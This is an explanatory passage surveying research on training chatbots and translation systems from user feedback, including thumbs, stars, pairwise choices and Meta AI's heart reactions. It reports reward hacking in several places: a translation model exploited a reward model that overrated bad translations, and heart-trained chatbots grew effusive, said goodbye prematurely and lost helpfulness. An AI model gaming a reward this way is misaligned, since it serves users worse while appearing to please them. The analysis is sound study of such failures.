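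Paid online workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on each of quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a maximum total of 35. In 2019, plain Q-learning averaged a total of 11.9, and the best version with the penalty averaged 14.7. In 2020, with a log about three times as large, the averages were 8.7 and 12.2.

### Votes, sentiment and human ratings

The researchers also trained bots on one cue at a time, such as users' upvotes and downvotes, to find out which cue worked best. The two experiments started from different dialogue models, since the 2019 model had extra training in recognising sentiment and topic. The later paper reports how raters judged both models.

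| Trained on | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| User laughter | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Questions asked by the bot | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Little repetition by the bot | not tested | 15.5 |
| Starting model, no reward | 18.6 | 16.0 |

In 2019, the bot trained on user sentiment performed best, well ahead of the one trained on votes. Jaques and colleagues had told users to vote, but they concluded that votes were still too rare to learn from and that signals in users' messages were a more scalable source of feedback.

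The 2020 results support this less well than the paper suggests. The bot trained to avoid repetition got the highest total. The bot trained on user sentiment got the highest score on the separate rating for quality, 2.60, but the bot trained on votes was close behind at 2.53 and had a slightly higher total. Each total has a margin of error of about 2 points, so these two bots were effectively tied. But the bot trained on votes didn't earn more upvotes than the others, which fits the explanation that there were too few votes to learn from.

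The last row of the table is more troubling because none of the bots got a higher total rating from users than the model it started from. In 2020 the best bot trained on the full mixture of cues scored 12.2, against 16.0 for the starting model. Users rated the trained bots lower even though they laughed more and wrote more positive messages when they talked to them.

Jaques and colleagues point to repetition. The trained bots repeated themselves more than the starting model, perhaps because they had learned to stick to the few kinds of exchange that got high rewards in a small log. People also tend to return compliments, so a bot that says it is happy to meet the user will often get a friendly answer, but the user may still rate the conversation poorly.

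### BlenderBot 3 and its thumbs

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The 175-billion-parameter language model could search the web and store notes about earlier conversations. Meta built it partly to study how a chatbot could keep improving from its users' feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced it, says the training would happen in large batches, not while people were chatting.

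Users could give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site asked why and offered choices such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers the first three and a half months, with 2.8 million responses in 228,000 conversations. About 2% of the responses got a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down. This feedback was sparse, but far more frequent than on Meta AI, where there was one heart per thousand messages. A banner told users that the bot had problems and that their feedback could be used to improve it, which may have encouraged them to give it.

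The team then asked paid annotators to judge a sample of responses without relying on the users' verdicts. Three annotators judged each response, and the majority decided.

| Feedback from the user | Share that annotators judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

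A thumbs-up added little information, because most responses were good anyway. Compared with no feedback, it raised the log-odds of a good rating from annotators by about 0.6, while a thumbs-down marking the response as off topic lowered them by 2.0. Scoring the two as +1 and −1 would therefore give the thumbs-up too much weight relative to the thumbs-down.

The table also shows that annotators often disagreed with users, approving of more than half the responses that users had marked as nonsensical. The users may still have been right, because a user knows what the question was meant to ask, while an annotator has only the text. Xu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign of how hard it is for people to judge conversation.

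### Careless and hostile users

Many people came to the site to provoke the bot. The team called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met this definition. Annotators judged 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others. Publicity seems to have made this worse. A small advertising test before the launch drew far fewer hostile users. After the launch and the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive.

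Someone who insults a chatbot may still give honest feedback. "Off topic" complaints were about as reliable in adversarial conversations as in ordinary ones. Annotators judged 36% of the responses with this complaint to be good in adversarial conversations and 39% in ordinary ones. Thumbs-ups were less reliable in adversarial conversations, where annotators approved of 81% of the responses with a thumbs-up and 77% of those with no feedback, compared with 92% and 85% in ordinary conversations. Presumably some users gave a thumbs-up when they had got the bot to say something offensive.

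To remove bad feedback, the team looked for users whose thumbs were hard to predict:

1. Split all the thumbs into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all but one part and have it predict the thumbs in the part left out. Repeat this until every thumb has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it. Statisticians call this cross-validation.
3. For each user, compute the share of thumbs that disagree with the predictions.
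4. If the share is above a chosen threshold, discard that user's feedback.

Judging users by their whole record makes sense because anyone will sometimes disagree with a classifier. One surprising thumb means little, but 15 out of 20 suggest that the user is careless or hostile. The method can't tell careless users from hostile ones, and it doesn't need to. A more serious problem is that it can't tell either kind from an honest user with unusual tastes. Cobot would have learned a separate policy for such a user, but this filter discards their feedback.

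The filter made little difference. A reward model trained on all the users' thumbs agreed with annotators on 80.7% of test messages, and filtering the thumbs raised this to 82.0%. Guessing would give about 50%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 annotator judgments reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered thumbs raised this only to 89.2%. Training on fewer than 2,000 annotator judgments was enough to reach 82.5%, which is higher than the result from about 80,000 user thumbs.

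This comparison favours the annotators, because annotators also labelled the test messages. Part of the gap may come from users and annotators looking for different things. But the gap shows that either trolls were not the main problem or the filter missed most of them. The first seems more likely, since users and annotators also often disagreed in ordinary conversations, where annotators approved of 54% of the responses that users had called nonsensical.

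The filter also depends on most users being honest. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan points out that coordinated trolls could overwhelm it through their number and consistency. The classifier would learn the trolls' labels, and the honest users' labels would then conflict with it. Ilagan also objects to the amount of computation cross-validation requires, and proposes a method inspired by automated essay scoring, which has long had to deal with differences between raters.

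The title's favorable mention of diligent trolls has a mathematical basis. If a troll reverses every label, the developer can recover the honest labels by reversing them again. Under Bayes' rule, this troll's thumbs-up has a negative value. Ratings from a user who taps at random are less useful because they have a value of zero, and no correction can extract information from them.

### From thumbs to BlenderBot 3x

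Xu and colleagues tested several ways to train a small version of BlenderBot 3 on users' thumbs ratings. The simplest was to train it directly on the 4% of responses that had ratings. The others used a reward model to label every response in the log as good or bad, including the unrated 96%.

The team trained the bot on good responses in the usual way, by making each word more probable. For bad responses, they used a method called the Cringe loss, because just making a word less probable doesn't specify what should replace it. For each word of a bad response, the method samples an alternative from the bot's most probable words at that point, and training makes the alternative more probable relative to the bad word. The team also kept the bot's original training data in the mixture.

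They measured the share of new responses that the reward model classified as good. They also scored, from 0 to 100, how much the wording of the responses overlapped with answers that lab members had written.

| Training of the small bot | Judged good by the reward model | Overlap with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original bot | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
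| Labels from a reward model trained on thumbs, annotators' judgments and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training directly on the thumbs ratings barely helped, and the overlap with expert answers fell. Using the same ratings to train a reward model that then labelled everything worked almost as well as using the richer data. The results in the first column are partly circular, because the reward model is grading bots that learned from its own labels. The second column doesn't have this problem and shows changes in the same direction, though they are small.

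In the second round, the improved bot wrote new responses, and the reward model labelled those too. The bot could then learn from its current mistakes instead of the old version's.

The team trained the full-size bot in three rounds and called the result BlenderBot 3x. On a sample of 213 conversations, annotators judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's responses good. The share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over the three rounds. The team then let users of the public site talk to both bots. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's responses and 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's, and a thumbs-down to 1.63% and 1.40%, respectively.

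The live test covered 957 conversations, or roughly 11,600 responses if the conversations were as long as the earlier ones. If each bot wrote half of the responses, BlenderBot 3x received about 80 more thumbs-ups than the other bot, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. It also received about 13 fewer thumbs-downs, but chance could easily explain a difference that small.

The improvement can't be attributed to users' thumbs ratings alone, because the reward model was also trained on data from annotators and existing safety data. After the first round, the team noticed that the model failed to flag some bad responses, and added hand-written rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also discarded responses labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages.

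Training the small bot to give better responses overall didn't make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64% of the original bot's responses were safe, compared with 60% after training on the reward model's labels. The team suggests that the labels reflected many things besides safety, and that some responses labelled good were unsafe.

They solved this by giving the bot examples of what to do, replacing unsafe responses with a polite suggestion to talk about something else. When they used a single stock sentence, the bot changed the subject all the time, and the share of its responses that the reward model rated good fell to 40%. They then varied the sentence to mention the topic and used the Cringe loss to discourage such sentences in harmless conversations. The share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.6%, and the reward model rated 90.4% of responses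 good, as many as before.

### What later systems kept

Users rarely tap a rating, so BlenderBot 3x used a reward model to predict ratings for responses that nobody had rated, and later developers kept this method. Meta used it with heart reactions when it trained the model behind Meta AI. The penalty for moving away from the original model, which kept Jaques's bots from asking nonsense questions, is now a standard part of RLHF.

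Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, but the classifier that Han and colleagues trained for Meta AI receives the conversation without the user's identity, so it can't learn that one person gives hearts freely and another almost never does. Meta's A/B test compares two versions side by side, which avoids comparing this month's reaction rate with last month's. But the versions can still differ in hearts for reasons unrelated to quality if people tap more because a new style surprises them, or less because they are content.

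## Star ratings and pairwise choices in machine translation

The users and annotators of BlenderBot 3 all judged one response at a time, so their disagreements don't show whether people judge more reliably when they compare two. Many researchers have assumed that they do, following Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of comparative judgment. Two studies of machine translation tested parts of this assumption in 2018. Translation suits such a test because its quality can also be measured without the raters, by comparing a translation with a human translation of the same text. The usual measure was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences the two share.

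### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

When shoppers on eBay's Spanish site hovered over a translated product title, they saw the English original and five stars for rating the translation. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) analysed 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles. About 58% of the titles averaged five stars.

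Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles, using written definitions of each star. Their average ratings had essentially no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave 1.0 to a title listing three varieties of bean, and the annotators gave it 4.66. Three more annotators looked at 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42% of them, and most of the ratings they agreed with were high.

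Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some were rating the photo, the product or the purchase. The annotators didn't agree well with each other either, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Product titles are hard to judge because they are strings of keywords, so the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the shoppers were careless.

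Training on the stars was a more direct test of whether they contained useful information.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 |
| Stars as reward | 28.2 |
| The same stars, shuffled among the translations | 28.2 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.5 |

The star ratings worked no better as a reward than random numbers. The training method itself worked. When the researchers replaced the stars with artificial ratings computed from human translations, BLEU rose to 30.2, and when they shuffled those ratings, it fell back to 28.2.

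Without the random selection, the fourth row would have suggested that the star ratings helped. The model improved because it was trained on translations of product titles from eBay's existing system, and it hardly mattered which titles the shoppers had liked. A developer who trains a chatbot on messages with hearts could run the same simple check by shuffling the hearts among the messages.

The team also trained a reward model on the star ratings and used its predictions in training. The predicted ratings went up, but BLEU stayed at 28.4, and the number of edits needed to turn the output into a human translation rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words. This was reward hacking, because the reward model had overrated translations with serious mistakes.

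### Feedback from shoppers' searches

eBay also had feedback that shoppers gave without meaning to. When a shopper typed a search in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. The researchers collected 164,065 cases in which the shopper had clicked on a title, and rewarded the model for using words from the shopper's own search. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". The reward favoured "candado", the shopper's word.

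The trained model reached a BLEU of 34.5, and its titles contained 68% of the words in shoppers' searches, compared with 46% for the starting model and 65% for eBay's existing system. Most of the gain over the starting model again came from imitation, since training on the clicked titles without the reward for matching words had already reached a BLEU of 34.4 and matched 63% of search words. The search feedback added about 5 percentage points of matching words and very little BLEU, which is a modest gain but more than the star ratings added.

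One likely reason is that shoppers have to choose their search words with some care to find what they want, while their star ratings don't affect whether they find it. A search also identifies which word to change, whereas a star rating applies to the whole title. Even so, the researchers had to combine the search-based reward with imitation, because otherwise the model would have learned to write titles containing only the search words.

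### Students rate and compare translated talks

The eBay study had no pairwise choices. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two formats on the same translations. ("Bandit feedback" is feedback on only the output that a person was shown, named after one-armed bandits.)

The study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. In the pairwise task, 14 students saw both translations of a sentence and chose the better one or "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice to measure how consistent each student's judgments were.

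The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two verdicts are equally common, people who answer at random disagree half the time. If they disagree on 29% of items instead, alpha is 1 − 0.29/0.50 = 0.42. For ratings, alpha treats a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

Some people hardly ever give a 5, while others give it to anything readable. To remove such habits, the researchers standardised each student's scores:

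standardised score = (rating − the student's average rating) / standard deviation of the student's ratings

Suppose a lenient student averages 4 and a strict one averages 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A rating of 3 then becomes −1 for the lenient student and +1 for the strict one.

| | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
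| Students' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent students | not reported | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Students agreed with each other about equally well on star ratings and pairwise choices, and standardising the ratings made agreement on them slightly higher than on the choices. Students were also more consistent with themselves when making pairwise choices, but with 30 students a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

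Pairwise comparison removes the need to standardise scores, because lenient and strict students face the same choice. But students said they struggled to choose between translations that were similar, or similarly bad. If they rate the translations separately, they can give both the same score, such as a 2.

The researchers then trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the pairwise choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the choices. They used each reward model to adapt a general translation model to TED talks. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the choices. The researchers conclude that ratings are easier to learn from.

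Ratings still beat choices by almost the same margin, 28.2 to 27.8, when the researchers replaced the students' judgments with error-free ones computed from human translations. The students' reliability therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. A simpler explanation is that 800 ratings contain more information than 400 choices between the same translations.

### The format of the question and the care of the rater

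The shoppers and the students used the same five-point scale, but the students' ratings of 800 translations improved a model and the shoppers' ratings of 69,412 titles didn't. The scale alone therefore can't explain why the shoppers' ratings didn't help. The two studies also differed in languages, texts and training methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much the raters' care contributed to the different results.

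In the student study, switching from unstandardised ratings to choices changed agreement by only 0.01, while keeping the 8 most self-consistent of the 16 students who gave ratings raised it from 0.28 to 0.51. But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, for example if a student always prefers the more literal translation. The selection also didn't improve the translations, since BLEU was 28.1 both with all the students and with only the selected ones. Averaging over 16 people had probably already removed much of the individual error.

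If a chat app asked users to choose between two responses instead of waiting for heart reactions, they would take the same amount of care.

Most later research on language models nevertheless used pairwise choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that researchers had promoted pairwise choices for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating their reliability.

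### Later tests with professionals and experts

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same texts in three ways.

| Task | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
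| Choosing the better of two, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing between two translations without marking errors was only slightly more reliable than judging one translation at a time, much as in the student study, but it cost about a third less. Marking errors side by side brought the biggest improvement. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% of the time if they saw them together.

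Pairwise choices did clearly better than ratings in a study of paintings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and to choose between them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for choices and 0.70 for ratings. The experts made far more choices than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. It tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as a painting's "artistic conception", which may make the result more relevant to chatbots than the translation studies. The researchers still needed ratings to put different categories of painting on a common scale.

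### Choices between language-model answers

Even careful annotators often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71% of the time, more often on law and technology than on the arts and daily life.

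Many disagreements are about whether one answer is better than the other or the two are tied. The five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had an alpha of 0.47 on 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie while the other chose an answer. People also change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them. Slight preferences were especially likely to change, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer had seemed much better.

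A choice that records only which answer is better also leaves out how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects dangerous medical advice with one that improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of three comparisons, although most people would want the first. They prove that no training method can always find the preferred model from such choices alone. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their choices are then identical, so any method gives them the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

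To fix this, they asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected 25,000 amounts, and each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices.

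In a full training run, using the amounts annotators named raised a small model's win rate against GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts from 3.8% to 5.9%. Plain choices did better where the answers differed only in style. The annotators never paid the amounts, and people may name different ones when the payment is imaginary. This study supports collecting preference strength, but it doesn't show that separate ratings beat comparisons, because the annotators still saw two answers.

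*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) came closer to a direct comparison by collecting both ratings and choices for the same answers. Its best reward model combined the two and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test for reward models, ahead of more than 140 others at the time.

When language models replace human annotators, pairwise comparison can be less reliable than absolute scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that the judging model was biased toward to the worse answers. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found pairwise judging more dependable than scoring, but the bias from the order of the answers was 1.23 times as large as the typical difference the test was meant to detect.

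### Weighting raters by reliability

Since people differ in how carefully they judge, developers can give some of them more weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common way to do this by adding a reliability number to the preference formula. Written here as k, it gives:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = sigmoid(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

With k = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If A leads by 1, an annotator with k = 1 picks it 73% of the time, one with k = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and one with k = 0 chooses at random.

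Developers rarely know in advance who is reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate it from the annotators' disagreements:

1. Estimate the true verdict on each pair (A, B or a tie) from all the annotators' votes.
2. Score each annotator by how well their votes match these verdicts.
3. Estimate the verdicts again, giving more weight to annotators with high scores.
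4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Training then gives more weight to the pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The 227 annotators in one dataset had an average reliability of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method classed 29% of the pairs as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% under a simple vote. It raised one model's win rate on the same set of difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%, but another model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

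Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that every label has the same chance of being reversed, rather than judging individual annotators. They cite estimates that 20–40% of the pairs in real datasets have unreliable labels. Their formula makes almost no adjustment for pairs whose labels strongly contradict the reward model, because many of these labels are mistakes. It is designed for random reversals, so it wouldn't correct systematic bias.

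Weighting people by reliability is harder with reactions than with annotators' choices. *REALM* (2026) estimated each annotator's reliability and ranked annotators of known reliability almost correctly. But the estimates themselves were poor when questions had only two possible answers. In one such dataset, even the reliable annotator scored just 0.28. Thumbs ratings also have only two possible values. Most users also give few ratings, and in Huang and colleagues' study, the lowest scores belonged mainly to annotators who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

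Their method also needs several people to judge the same pair, but a response in a private chat normally has only one reader. BlenderBot 3's developers had to use a classifier's predictions in place of a second rater.

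## Meta AI and the heart reaction

Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions from private chats, where no second reader could confirm that a message deserved its heart. Han and colleagues wrote the fullest public account of training a language model on an emoji. They explain why they chose the heart, compare three versions of the chatbot in tests with real users, and describe how the version that received the most hearts learned to say goodbye too early.

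### Why the team chose hearts

Meta could have used other signals, such as thumbs ratings, the mood of the user's next message, or whether the user came back the next day. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that such choices often begin with "vibes" and are checked later.

The researchers measured long-term satisfaction by whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. For each user, they calculated the share of first-day messages that got each reaction. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of staying active changed with these shares, controlling for how many prompts the user had sent that day and how often they had generated images.

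| Reaction on the first day | Odds of staying, for each extra 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | × 0.93 |

If 30% of users stay, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.08 raises them to 0.46, which means that 31.6% stay.

Ten percentage points is a large difference for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. It is the difference between a user who gave one heart in ten messages and a user who gave none. Training later raised the average heart rate by at most 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held for such small changes, this increase would keep only about 45 more users per million.

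Hearts probably don't cause people to keep using the chatbot. Someone who enjoys chatbots may give hearts and come back regardless of what the chatbot writes. Counting prompts separates heavy users from light ones, but two people who send the same number of prompts can still differ in how much they like the product. The A/B test assigned users to versions at random, so it could have shown whether a model that gets more hearts also keeps more users, but Han and colleagues don't report retention for those versions.

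The regression also favours hearts less clearly than the team's choice suggests. A ten-point drop in thumbs-downs goes with odds 1.075 times as high (1/0.93), almost the same as a ten-point rise in hearts (1.08). All three results are statistically significant, but without margins of error it is unclear whether 1.08 is really higher than 1.05. The team also chose hearts because they tended to appear on encouraging, positive responses, so training on them was likely from the start to change the chatbot's tone.

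Retention would be a more direct target, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a response. A user who comes back after ten days may have read dozens of messages, and the data don't show which one led to the return.

### What a heart score means

The team called its heart reward model P[Love]. Its scores are inflated because the team had raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, and the size of the error follows from the odds. In real traffic there is one message with a heart for every 999 without, and in the training data there is one for every 9. The odds in training are therefore 999/9 = 111 times too high, and dividing by 111 corrects them:

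true odds of a heart = [score / (1 − score)] / 111

| Score from P[Love] | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

A score of 0.5 looks like a coin toss, but a message with that score would get a heart about once in 112 times.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured this kind of error in classifiers built from decision trees and found that it was largest when the event was rarest. Recalibrating the scores on separate data removed most of the error without changing the order of the scores.

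However, averaging uncorrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose every message from model A scores 0.1, while 90% of model B's messages score 0.02 and the other 10% score 0.7. Model A has the higher average score, 0.10 against 0.09. But after correction, model A would get hearts on 0.1% of its messages and model B on 0.22%, because the few messages with very high scores get most of the hearts. Han and colleagues compared models by their average scores. The averages for the three versions they tested are between 0.022 and 0.029, over twenty times the real heart rate, so they evidently used uncorrected scores.

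Labelling every message without a heart as 0 causes a different problem, because a zero doesn't mean that the user disliked the message. Wang and colleagues list this lack of definite negatives as one of the two main difficulties of learning from such feedback. On Meta AI, the zeros even include messages that got a thumbs-up. P[Love] therefore learned which messages prompt people to tap a heart, and a message can be exactly what the user needed without getting one.

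The team tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given a random message with a heart and a random message without one, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. This is a good result for predicting hearts, but the two messages could come from different conversations, so part of the accuracy may come from recognising the kind of chat that tends to get hearts.

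*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reported that the history of the user or the ad was more useful for predicting clicks than any other kind of information. P[Love] doesn't receive the user's identity, so it had to rely on the conversation. Leaving out the user's history makes sense for a reward, because the chatbot can change its responses but not its readers. However, if people who give many hearts also tend to chat in a certain style, P[Love] may learn to predict hearts from that style.

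### Refusals and facts

People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, such as a refusal to help with something dangerous. The team tried using a small safety classifier to remove the misleading examples from the training data, but this barely helped. They then left hostile conversations in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to keep the chatbot from complying with requests it should refuse.

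P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers only when they believed the answers were correct. A user who asks when a medicine expires usually can't tell the right date from a plausible wrong one, so both may get a heart. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The responses that P[Love] scored highly fit that conclusion. They included a farewell that told the user to "keep shining your light" and a pep talk, in street slang, about leaving the thug life behind. The team had checked that P[Love] didn't simply reward length. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with response length, so writing more would do little to raise the chatbot's score, but there was no similar safeguard against warmth.

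### Training with three rewards

The team started from Llama 3 70B, which could already follow instructions, and adapted a method from other Meta researchers. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts into tasks and gave each task a suitable reward model. They objected to the usual practice of adding several rewards together with the same weights for every prompt, because a mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but can produce risky answers to dangerous ones. One task was meant to make the chatbot more engaging, and for it they used likes and dislikes from annotators who chatted with the model.

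Han and colleagues replaced those annotators with real users. Their version had three tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Source of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Instructions and reasoning problems | Annotators' pairwise preferences | 0.7 |
| Safety | Attempts to provoke harmful answers | Annotators' judgments of safety | 0.3 |
| Hearts | Prompts from real users | P[Love] | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |

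The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, called baseline, moderate and aggressive, which differed only in the weight given to hearts. The weights don't have to sum to 1, but as a share of their total, hearts had 9% in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

Training favoured the best of four responses to each prompt and limited how far the model could drift. It ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, which took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

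In this design, a task's weight sets how strongly its examples change the model. The three scores aren't blended for each response, so only P[Love] scored the chatbot's answers to prompts from the hearts task. If the chatbot answered one of these prompts with a cheerful goodbye to someone who had just said hello, the helpfulness reward model didn't score the answer. Helpfulness training could counteract this habit only through what the chatbot learned from other prompts.

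### Predicted hearts and real hearts

Before training on P[Love], the team checked whether its scores could predict how users would react to a new model. They had ten earlier, already A/B-tested versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the P[Love] scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave heart reactions in the A/B tests. With only ten models, the confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a strong correlation.

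However, none of the ten models had been trained on P[Love]. A model trained to score highly on it may learn to produce responses that P[Love] overrates, and the correlation would then no longer hold. The new A/B test covered this case. Each of the three versions answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from P[Love] | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
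| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the margins of error that Han and colleagues give for the live results, roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%.

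The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users already gave many hearts. The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment-detection program also rated them as more positive, but their length hardly changed. When a user said thanks, the baseline replied "No worries, take care!", while a version trained on hearts wished the user a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity.

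### How certain the increases are

For every million prompts, the baseline would have received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Han and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the moderate version's about 3% of the time (p = 0.034), and one as large as the aggressive version's about 4 times in a billion.

Their formula treats each prompt as an independent trial, but one person sends many prompts, and someone who has given one heart is more likely to give another. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), in *Online Experiments*, describe the same problem in counts of clicks per page view. This mistake makes the margin of error too small, so too many experiments appear to have worked.

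In *Mind Your Units*, Steiner (2016) simulated 95% intervals calculated without accounting for users who supply more than one observation. A correct 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. The simulated intervals contained it only 90% of the time when 18% of users supplied more than one observation, and 77% of the time when users supplied 2.2 observations on average. The simulated users differed strongly from each other, so these numbers don't carry over directly to hearts.

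If, for example, everyone who gives a heart gives exactly two, the 1,000 hearts come from 500 people, and the margin of error is 41% wider than the formula implies. The p-value for the moderate version then rises from 0.034 to about 0.13, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The aggressive version's increase would still be clearly significant, since its margin of error would have to triple before chance became a reasonable explanation.

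So training on hearts can almost certainly increase hearts, but the evidence is weak for the moderate version, which Han and colleagues prefer. In the paper's summary, they claim up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that achieved 28% lost the most helpfulness and showed the worst response patterns.

### The cost in helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues report that the average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model and have no fixed zero. If every score were 10 points higher, the same drop would be about 2% instead of 16%.

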